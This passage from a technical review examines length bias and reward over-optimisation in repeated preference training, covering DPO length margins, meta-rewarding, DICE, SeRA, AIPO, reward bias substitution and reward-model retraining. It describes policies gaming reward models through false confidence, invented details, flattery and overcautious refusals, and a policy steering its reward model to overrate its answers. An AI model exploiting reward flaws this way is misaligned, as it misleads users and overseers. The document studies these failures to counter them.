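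The results on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult user requests, were also disappointing. A single round of DPO scored 22.1%, three rounds with the margin scored 20.7%, and three rounds without it scored 18.1%. The gap between the first two figures is small, given that *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports 95% confidence intervals of about two points either side for policies of similar strength on the same benchmark. Still, the second and third rounds added 21 points on AlpacaEval and apparently nothing on Arena-Hard.

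### Choosing shorter winners

Developers can also control length when they choose the training pairs, without changing the DPO loss. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this while extending Yuan and colleagues' method. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. It also compares its own gradings and is trained on the better ones, which is meant to improve its judging.

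The length rule treats all answers graded near the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. Among the answers graded near the bottom, it picks the longest as the loser. A parameter, ρ, sets the width of each group as a share of the range of grades. If the grades for a prompt run from 3 to 4.5 and ρ is 0.4, every answer graded 3.9 or higher belongs to the top group, so a short answer graded 4.0 can win over a long one graded 4.5. Setting ρ to 0 turns the rule off.

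The researchers ran four rounds with this method and four with plain self-rewarding, which leaves out training on gradings. "Start" is the policy after a short stage of learning to grade.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-rewarding: characters | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |
| Meta-rewarding: ρ | – | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
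| Meta-rewarding: length-controlled win rate (%) | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Self-rewarding: characters | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |
| Self-rewarding: ρ | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Self-rewarding: length-controlled win rate (%) | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |

Length hardly changed in either run, but the rule explains only part of this, because answers stayed just as short in the first three rounds of self-rewarding, when the rule was off. Other choices may have helped. In the first round, the researchers dropped pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters. They also saved the policy after each of ten passes through a round's data and chose which version to keep, often one from the first or second pass. The starting policy's answers were already much longer than those of Yuan and colleagues' Llama 2 model, which may have left less room for growth.

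The fourth round of meta-rewarding provides a better test because the researchers repeated it with several values of ρ. Answers started at 2,064 characters and grew to 2,212 with the rule off and to 2,127 with ρ at 0.3, close to the setting for the two previous rounds. With ρ at 0.4, they shrank to 2,003. Keeping the old setting would therefore have let answers grow by about 3%, much as in each of the two previous rounds. At that rate, answers would be about a third longer after ten rounds.

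Meanwhile, the judge became less discriminating. When the policy compared two gradings of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time at first and 98% a round later. Training on these preferences raised the average grade for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. When most grades are close to the maximum, small random differences partly determine which answers count as near the top. The researchers trained the judging skill only in the first two rounds, but the same model continued to grade answers after that.

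### Refitting the penalty each round

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* introduces DICE, which replaces this manual adjustment with an automatic search. In every round, DICE searches for the per-character penalty on the implicit reward, α, at which preferred and rejected responses have the same average length. It also mixes in pairs from the original preference data, called replay, so that the policy does not learn only from pairs ranked by its own implicit reward. The best share of replayed pairs was half for Zephyr 7B and a tenth for Llama 3 8B.

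The table shows how these choices affected Zephyr after one round.

| Control | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,570 | 13.3 |
| Fitted α | 2,109 | 18.9 |
| Fitted α with replay | 1,848 | 19.0 |
| Twice the fitted α | 876 | 14.4 |
| Length margin in the loss, 0.02 | 2,629 | 16.3 |
| Length margin in the loss, 0.05 | 2,030 | 16.0 |

A margin of 0.02 had kept length steady for Liu and colleagues, but here it made answers no shorter than no control did. Doubling the fitted α cut answer length by more than half. Because length is so sensitive to these settings, and their effects depend on the model and data, it makes sense to fit the penalty to each new batch of pairs. However, the search treats any difference in average length as bias, even if the longer answers are better.

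Even with refitting, the gains lasted only two rounds. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%, but fell to 14.0% in the third round. Llama's rose from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6%, but fell to 20.6%. Raw win rates also fell by about five points in the third round. Longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the decline, since they usually raise the raw win rate. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to it.

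### Using the policy's own probabilities

DICE corrects for length explicitly. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) try to reduce length bias without measuring length. After an ordinary first round, they keep the 70% of the original pairs on which the policy's implicit reward most clearly separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. They then add pairs of the policy's own answers with large gaps in implicit reward. They argue that models learn clear preferences first and pick up incidental features, such as length, later and from more ambiguous pairs.

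For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, response length explained 13% of the variation in implicit reward after training on all the original pairs, and 8% after training on the selected ones. Training on the selected pairs also took fewer steps, which may account for part of the difference.

That measurement used winning answers from the preference dataset, where Park and colleagues had found that length bias can stay hidden. The risk of length bias is greater with the policy's own answers. SeRA builds new pairs from the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, without adjusting for length. The same procedure favoured much longer answers in DICE until the researchers added their correction.

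SeRA's main experiments ran for three rounds, and Ko and colleagues extended one TinyLlama run to five. Its win rate against the starting policy was 70.2% after the second round, 73.1% after the third, 74.5% after the fourth and 74.8% after the fifth. Claude 3 judged these comparisons and was told to ignore length, but the scores were not statistically corrected for it. The gains were levelling off, but the scores are weak evidence about response length.

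In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated why training on a policy's own answers makes them longer. They gave Mistral 7B one round of DPO, using the same ranking model, PairRM, to choose the winners in each run. Its responses averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' answers and 2,198 after training on its own. Further rounds increased length again.

Shen and colleagues think the similarity of the policy's own answers is part of the problem. On a scale where 1 means the same, preferred and rejected answers had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models. PairRM then has to choose between answers that differ little in quality, and DPO still trains the policy to raise the probability of one relative to the other. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, but in repeated rounds it still led to much longer answers than the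 other methods they tested.

Their own method, AIPO, gives more weight to the reference model's view of each pair:

Loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − (1 + α) β log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Setting AIPO's α to 0 gives ordinary DPO. The full method adds a term that rewards the policy for making the winning answer more likely. Because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, a longer winner usually starts with less weight in training. In the paper's data, the log-probability of Mistral's own answers fell by about 0.27 per token. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.05, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser would start with a weight of 0.47, and one 100 tokens shorter with 0.53. A length margin of 0.02 makes the difference between these weights much larger. The reference model's preference depends on more than length, so AIPO is only partly a length penalty.

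After AIPO training, answers averaged 2,423 characters for Mistral 7B, 1,977 for Llama 3 8B and 1,986 for Gemma 2 9B. Each figure comes from the round with the highest Arena-Hard win rate, so the figures do not show what happened if training continued. Length problems were generally milder in stronger starting models and severe in two versions of Mistral 7B. A control that works on one model may therefore have had an easier test than it would on another.

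### How long the controls last

How much these experiments show about whether a control keeps working depends on the number of rounds, whether the researchers adjusted the control along the way, and what scored the responses.

| Method | DPO rounds | Length control between rounds | Scorer during training | Main evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original self-rewarding | 2 | None | The current policy | GPT-4 |
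| Length margin in DPO | 3 | Off in round 1, then constant | Starling, fixed | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Meta-rewarding | 4 | Changed by hand | The current policy | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DICE | 3 | Refitted every round | Implicit reward, updated | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SeRA | 3, with one run of 5 | Constant selection rule, no length term | Implicit reward, updated | Claude 3 |
| AIPO | Best of several | Constant | PairRM, fixed | GPT-4 Turbo |

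Liu and colleagues' length margin is the clearest success for a constant penalty, but it covers only two rounds, and the researchers chose β again in each round from three candidate values. Longer sequences exist, such as NVIDIA's eight successive runs, but programs checked most of the answers there, so those runs do not test whether a length penalty can counteract a biased reward model.

A fixed scorer's length bias at least stays the same, whereas an updated scorer's biases can grow, as they did in meta-rewarding. None of the experiments compares the two types of scorer under the same length control, so it's unclear which keeps a length penalty effective for longer.

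Preferences shared by the scorer and the evaluator may also inflate the results. GPT-4 supplied the rankings in Nectar, Starling learned from those rankings, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the finished policies. The length correction would not remove gains from other preferences these models share.

The DICE researchers tuned β on AlpacaEval itself, but they also tested the policies on Arena-Hard with a judge from a different company, Mistral Large, which is a partial safeguard. Llama's length-controlled score on Arena-Hard rose from 22.3% to 33.5% after one round and 39.1% after two, so its early gains did not depend only on having GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The researchers evaluated the third round, in which performance fell, only on AlpacaEval.

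## What models exploit once length is penalised

A length penalty makes long answers less rewarding, but training still pushes the policy towards anything else that raises the score. If shorter answers tend to share another feature that the reward model overrates, such as a confident tone, the policy can move towards that feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A developer who checks only length may miss the new bias and conclude that the penalty worked.

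### A length penalty that reduced factual accuracy

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value, and kept β at 0.02.

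They then asked each policy 1,000 open-ended general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and told it to state the probability that its answer was right. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so at 0.5 the stated confidence does not help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
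| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence where they started, so the penalty caused the damage. The damage did not show up on MMLU, where the policy only has to pick a letter. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise.

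Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that policies use extra words to hedge, so a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score confident answers more highly. This accounts for the rise in confidence better than for the loss of accuracy, because removing "probably" from an answer doesn't make it wrong. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that increase came from the policy getting more answers wrong. The researchers did not measure whether the policy refused more questions, or whether confidence had more influence on the reward after training. They used only one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

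In other set-ups, the policy may shift to exploiting something other than length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied a length penalty to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. That evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison against unpenalised policies.

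### Biases that remain in reward models

*One Bias After Another*, which shares its two lead authors with the GRPO study, supports the first half of this explanation. It tests five open reward models, including the Skywork model from the GRPO experiment. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. The Skywork model therefore favoured confident answers even without a length penalty.

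The reward models also favoured answers in certain positions, answers in the writing styles of particular language models, and answers that agreed with the user. To correct a bias, the researchers averaged a reward model's internal activations over each of two sets of answers, such as hedged and direct ones. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, then removed the part of each activation along that direction before computing the score. This reduced the biases involving length, hedging and position without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard benchmark. After the correction for hedging, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. Biases towards agreement and writing style were harder to remove this way.

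In a separate audit of the same Skywork model, Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with those of a stronger judge. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward but made the answer worse in the judge's view, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Correcting for length and confidence would leave these preferences available to exploit, though a policy will not necessarily learn all of them.

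Models may also exploit agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although the GRPO experiment showed no significant change in how often the policy gave in to a user's objection.

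### Substitution and overcorrection

Suppose someone asks whether yoghurt is safe a week after its date. A good answer would be "It is probably fine if it has stayed cold, but throw it away if there is any mould." Under a length penalty, the policy might learn to answer only "It is probably fine." This is overcorrection, because the penalty has removed useful advice without increasing any other bias. The policy might instead learn to answer "Yes, yoghurt is always safe for two weeks", which is substitution, because false certainty has replaced the extra length.

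Lamparth and colleagues compare the policies trained with and without a correction, measuring true quality and the average level of each unwanted feature other than the one they corrected.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

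The definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a fall, so it covers more than the name suggests.

To test for overcorrection, a developer can retrain with half or a quarter of the correction. If a weaker version beats no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying useful information. The newer reward models that penalise long answers seem to be overcorrected already, because their developers selected training data to remove the preference for length.

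### Why a fixed set of answers cannot tell them apart

Most reward-model benchmarks score a fixed set of prewritten answers. They can show that length no longer predicts the score after a length correction, but the correction's effect on a policy depends on which features occur together in the answers that policy writes. If the policy's shorter answers also sound more confident, reducing the reward for length will make its answers sound more confident, regardless of how length and confidence are related in the benchmark.

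Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple model in which answers vary in length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, the corrected reward leaves out length, and true reward is quality alone. If the features are normally distributed and training finds the best policy under the KL penalty, the correction changes the policy's averages as follows:

Change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence)/β

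Change in quality = −Cov(length, quality)/β

The covariances are taken over the reference model's answers. The table shows four possible reference models, with β set to 1 and a variance of 1 for each feature. It uses a negative covariance between length and confidence, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The published proof uses a positive covariance, but the argument is the same.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
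| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the fixed test set are the same in every row, so every possible test score is the same too, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. More generally, the first theorem states that for any β, there are four reference models that give identical results on the fixed set but lead to these four outcomes.

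The theorem shows that a good score on a fixed set can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show how often a good score is misleading. Such scores still carry some information. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models of varying quality and found that benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO.

The proof also requires the test answers to come from a source other than the reference model. If they come from the reference model and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

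The second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome from the trained policies' answers alone, by measuring true quality and every other unwanted feature in answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the reference model's answers, that no feature is a combination of the others, and that each can vary while the rest stay fixed. It is stated for policies that solve the KL-penalised problem exactly.

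This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the two measurements define the outcomes. In practice, these measurements are hard to obtain. Developers rarely have a trustworthy measure of true quality, and nobody has a complete list of unwanted features. A test can therefore rule out substitution only among the features it covers. It also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became too confident on some questions and too hesitant on others.

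A correction can also change the size of the scores without changing their order. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, but does not change benchmark accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

### Testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling to re-test two published length corrections. One was the method from *One Bias After Another*. The other, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), estimates the typical reward at each answer length and subtracts it from the score. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models were each used to select the highest-scoring answers with and without each correction.

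With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives these within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against answers picked by the uncorrected reward model.

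| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, direction removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
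| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

With calibration, all three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. Removing the length direction worked better for four of the five models. With the AllenAI model, however, removing it almost eliminated the correlation with length but gave the lowest win rate in the table. So a correction that works within prompts can still make the chosen answers worse.

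Calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the other changes it caused were below one percentage point. The researchers did not tune calibration for each reward model. They also did not measure confidence or other features here, so they can't say whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

### What the survey of 30 works implies

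Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to establish a clean success. Five, including the two corrections above, had at least one setting in which quality fell. Twelve reported better results from policies or selected answers but did not track a full set of other unwanted features. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

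One of the five is Park and colleagues' length margin for DPO. On Reddit summaries with β at 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

The survey does not show that the other 25 methods failed. *ODIN*, for example, is among the twelve with better results. Its higher ratings at equal length are good evidence of an improvement, though the policy might also have become more confident or more flattering. Most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard of proof. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment tracked only confidence and sycophancy besides length, so it could not have shown success across other features either.

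### Forecasting where a policy will move

The formulas in the proof suggest a cheaper check, because developers can measure covariances before they train anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample answers from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and predict:

Change in a feature ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

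At the exact optimum, κ is 1/β, as in Lamparth and colleagues' formulas. Early in training, κ instead grows with the learning rate and the number of steps.

Suppose four answers to a prompt have 100, 150, 200 and 250 tokens, with stated confidence of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The covariance of length and confidence is about −3.1. A penalty of 0.01 points per token changes each score by −0.01 times the answer's length, so the covariance between confidence and the change in score is about +0.031. We would therefore expect confidence to rise.

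To test the method, Wang and colleagues built eight edited reward models that raised or lowered the scores for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. After fixing their forecasts, they trained for 200 steps against each edited model and an unedited control, starting from each of six policies with 1.7 billion parameters. They excluded two edits from the main analysis, under a rule set beforehand, because too many answers reached the length limit. Both edits had lowered the reward for headings and raised it for summaries.

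For the other six edits, the covariance forecast was correct for all 20 changes whose predicted direction was the same at every starting policy. It explained 82% of the response in headings, list markers and length. An alternative forecast, based only on how the reward for each listed feature had changed, explained 50%. Most of the difference was in length, where the alternative explained 7% and the covariance forecast 84%. Longer answers with headings had also gained reward, which cannot be seen from a list of the edited features.

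The method also worked with each of three better reward models. Formatting and length increased each time, as forecast, but gold reward also rose early in training. An increase in a suspicious feature is therefore a reason to check quality, but it does not prove that quality has fallen.

Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for less time. Between steps 20 and 30, the predicted ranking of the six edits by the gap between proxy and gold reward matched the observed one, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking had reversed, so a 30-step trial would have favoured the wrong edits. The three replacement reward models kept their order. Policies moved furthest after edits that lowered the reward for headings, which may explain the reversal, but in a later test gold reward did not fall with the distance moved.

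The main tests covered one small policy and features that simple rules can detect, such as headings. They did not test whether the method would have predicted the rise in confidence in the GRPO experiment.

### What could happen over several rounds

Lamparth and colleagues argue that repeated corrections can pass a bias from one round to the next, but they did not test this over multiple rounds. Suppose a length penalty makes the policy overconfident in the first round. Developers notice and penalise confidence in the second, and the policy starts inventing supporting details, which the Skywork model also scores too highly. With a moving reference model, the KL penalty would also stop discouraging the overconfidence.

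In the three-round runs with a DPO length margin, maths accuracy fell while length held steady. The models may have exploited confidence instead of length, but the researchers did not measure confidence.

There is better evidence that a forecast made in one round can be wrong by the next. Wang and colleagues lowered the reward for formatting and recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. With β at 0.02, the incentive to change formatting had roughly doubled, and with β at 0.005 it had reversed. A developer would therefore need new samples and a new forecast before each round.

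Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained policy's own answers, and repeating the test with a second reference model from a different family. In repeated training, small changes in these features can add up as drift does, so it would make sense to compare each policy with the original model too.

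## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

Length penalties and similar corrections adjust a reward model trained on earlier answers. Developers can also retrain the reward model before each round on new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. This addresses the cause of over-optimisation more directly than any other control, but it is expensive because every round needs new judgements.

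### Why reward models struggle at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave an early rationale for retraining the reward model in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their team at Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons, and first checked how well the reward model's scores predicted people's preferences. For helpfulness, the scores were mostly reliable, in that people preferred the higher-scoring answer about as often as the Bradley-Terry formula implies for the difference between the two scores.

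The reward model became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Some of this is unavoidable, since two excellent answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But the early policies also produced few excellent answers, so the reward model had few to learn from.

Training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. To test how reliable those scores are, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two. Both models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The test can't detect errors that both models share, so the gap probably understates the problem.

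Their remedy was to collect crowdworkers' comparisons of the best available policy's answers, add them to the old comparisons, train a new reward model and a new policy, and repeat the process roughly every week. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the range of the new comparisons. They partly addressed this by deploying several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

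Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these had also benefited from about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two reward models, each trained on 44,000 comparisons. The first model's data contained only early policies' answers, while the second's was divided equally between early answers, answers picked by best-of-n and answers from the repeatedly trained policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, which suggests that the newer mixture was more useful at equal size. The experiment does not separate the effect of the best-of-n answers from that of the later policies' answers.

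The KL penalty explains little of these results. Its weight was 0.001, so a drift of 100 nats lowered the policy's reward by only 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

New comparisons become harder to learn from as the policy improves. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from the early policies, 70% of pairs chosen by best-of-n and 67% of pairs from the repeatedly trained policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of those later policies still did not match the reward model's predictions.

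### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of carrying data and models from one round to the next, which Bai and colleagues did not do. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of crowdworkers, and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. Their policy was Pythia-410M, first trained to imitate good answers (the supervised model). In each of the four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, fitted a reward model from the same starting checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for most configurations and four for one.

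In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. When the researchers pooled all comparisons and restarted the policy from the supervised model each round, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, and the policy earned a higher gold score at a given divergence.

Wolf and colleagues fitted the reward model to the latest round's comparisons only, to all comparisons so far, or to a sample the size of one round's data, drawn equally from every round. Using all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling worked slightly better than using only the latest round.

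By the fourth round, pooling had given the reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the alternatives had given it 1,000, and Wolf and colleagues attribute pooling's advantage to the extra data. That is a reason to keep old comparisons, but it doesn't show that they are as useful as new ones. The two smaller datasets are cleaner evidence for retraining, because they were no larger than the first round's, yet the policies trained with them avoided the first round's collapse.

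**How to combine reward models.** After four rounds, a developer has four reward models and four sets of comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the latest model, averaging all the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single model. With 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging was significantly better than using the latest model. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked much better, and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Each of these reward models had learned from a different policy's answers, whereas the members of an ordinary ensemble learn from the same data.

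**Where to start the policy.** The new policy can start from the supervised model, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend of weights:

start of round k = (1 − η) · start of round k−1 + η · policy at the end of round k−1

Setting η to 1 continues from the previous policy. A smaller value undoes part of the previous round's training.

Starting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice, and policies restarted this way improved in every round. Policies continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The data did not cause this failure, because the restarted policies improved under the same sampling rule. Blended policies improved steadily on average but did not reach the scores of the restarted ones, and blending did not fix the seeds that had failed badly.

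Wolf and colleagues think continued policies fail partly because their answers lose variety. Reinforcement learning can only favour answers that the policy samples. If a policy gives nearly the same bad answer every time, even a perfect reward model has almost no better answers to reward. Restarting restores the variety but discards whatever the policy had learned, so the policy has to learn it again from the new reward model.

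Most methods gained little after the third round. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining also predicts shrinking gains, but it assumes that each round continues from the previous one, which was the least successful choice here.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every configuration. The distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once a policy had drifted beyond the answers in the comparisons. Retraining moves the region where the reward model is reliable, but the policy leaves that region again if the round is long enough.

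### What the weak KL penalty leaves open

Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001. At 200 nats, where the first round collapsed, the penalty was only 0.02 points, so the policies could drift far in each round. This suits a study of over-optimisation but makes the results a weaker guide to ordinary training.

With a stronger penalty, the first policy might never have collapsed, and retraining would have had less to repair. Continuing from the previous policy might also have worked better, since its failures followed severe over-optimisation in earlier rounds. Stopping each round early could have a similar effect, and Wolf and colleagues recommend it for anyone who doesn't restart from the supervised model. Their experiments did not vary the penalty strength or test early stopping.

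The penalty also affects whether repeated retraining converges. Wolf and colleagues draw on the theory of performative prediction, which deals with models that change the data they later have to predict. In their setting, a reward model is stable if retraining it on comparisons produced by a policy trained against it yields the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that retraining converges to a stable reward model, but only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers.

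PPO doesn't generally meet this condition. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, when β is 0.0001, raising an answer's reward by 0.001 points multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When β is 0.1, the same change raises them by 1%. A stronger KL penalty should therefore make successive rounds less erratic, although a policy that stops far short of the exact solution will change less sharply than these figures imply.

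### When retraining preserves the errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic about this retraining in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The reward model learns from the policy's answers, so the policy influences the reward model's future errors. Ordinary training does not account for this influence.

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite invented studies. The policy learns to write such answers, and they soon dominate the new comparisons. If the labels are accurate, retraining should lower their scores. But a small reward model may be able to lower them only by becoming less accurate on other kinds of answers. With few comparisons of those kinds to correct it, the reward model may start to overrate something new, which the policy then learns to produce. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting decline alignment collapse.

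They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by choosing its answers, and the reward model responds by fitting the comparisons. A policy that took this response into account would maximise an effective reward:

effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

The answer's influence, I(x, y), is how the reward model's parameters would shift if retraining gave that answer slightly more weight. The vector g describes how a shift in those parameters would change the policy's average score. Their product, the steering term, estimates how much the policy will raise or lower its score after retraining by writing this answer now.

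If the labels are accurate, the steering term is usually negative for overrated answers and positive for underrated ones, because retraining on an overrated answer will lower the scores of similar answers, while retraining on an underrated one will raise them. Adding the term therefore discourages the policy from exploiting errors that retraining would correct.

The formula does not in itself favour honesty, since the policy still maximises a proxy reward. Gauthier and colleagues note that answers receive a bonus if they push the reward model towards overrating them. If the judges like confident inventions, training the reward model on such answers raises their scores further, and a policy whose objective accounts for this effect has an even stronger incentive to produce them.

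### Adding the steering term

Gauthier and colleagues' foresighted policy optimisation approximates influence, because computing it exactly is impractical for a large reward model. In the simplest version, the correction subtracts the product of the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer and the squared size of the score's gradient. The gradient measures how easily training on that answer would change its score.

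For example, suppose one answer scores 3 but deserves 1, another scores 2.5 and deserves 2.5, and the squared gradient is 0.5 for both. With a correction strength of 1, the first answer's excess of 2 lowers its score to 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, while the second stays at 2.5 because it has no excess. The correction therefore makes training favour the second answer instead of the first.

This version requires the true quality of every candidate answer, and a developer who had that could train on it directly. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the two most recent reward models. If the latest update reduced an answer's lead over a comparison answer, the method treats the earlier lead as too large. In the language-model test, the estimated direction of the error was correct about 93% of the time.

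That test started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt and was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. The reward model then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen Llama model. Afterwards, a Qwen model judged the policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

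| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction using true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Lookahead correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |
| Correction using true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8 |

The 54.6% figure is the more relevant one for a developer, but the evidence for it is limited. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and all the results come from a single training seed. The reported p-value of 0.029 accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs.

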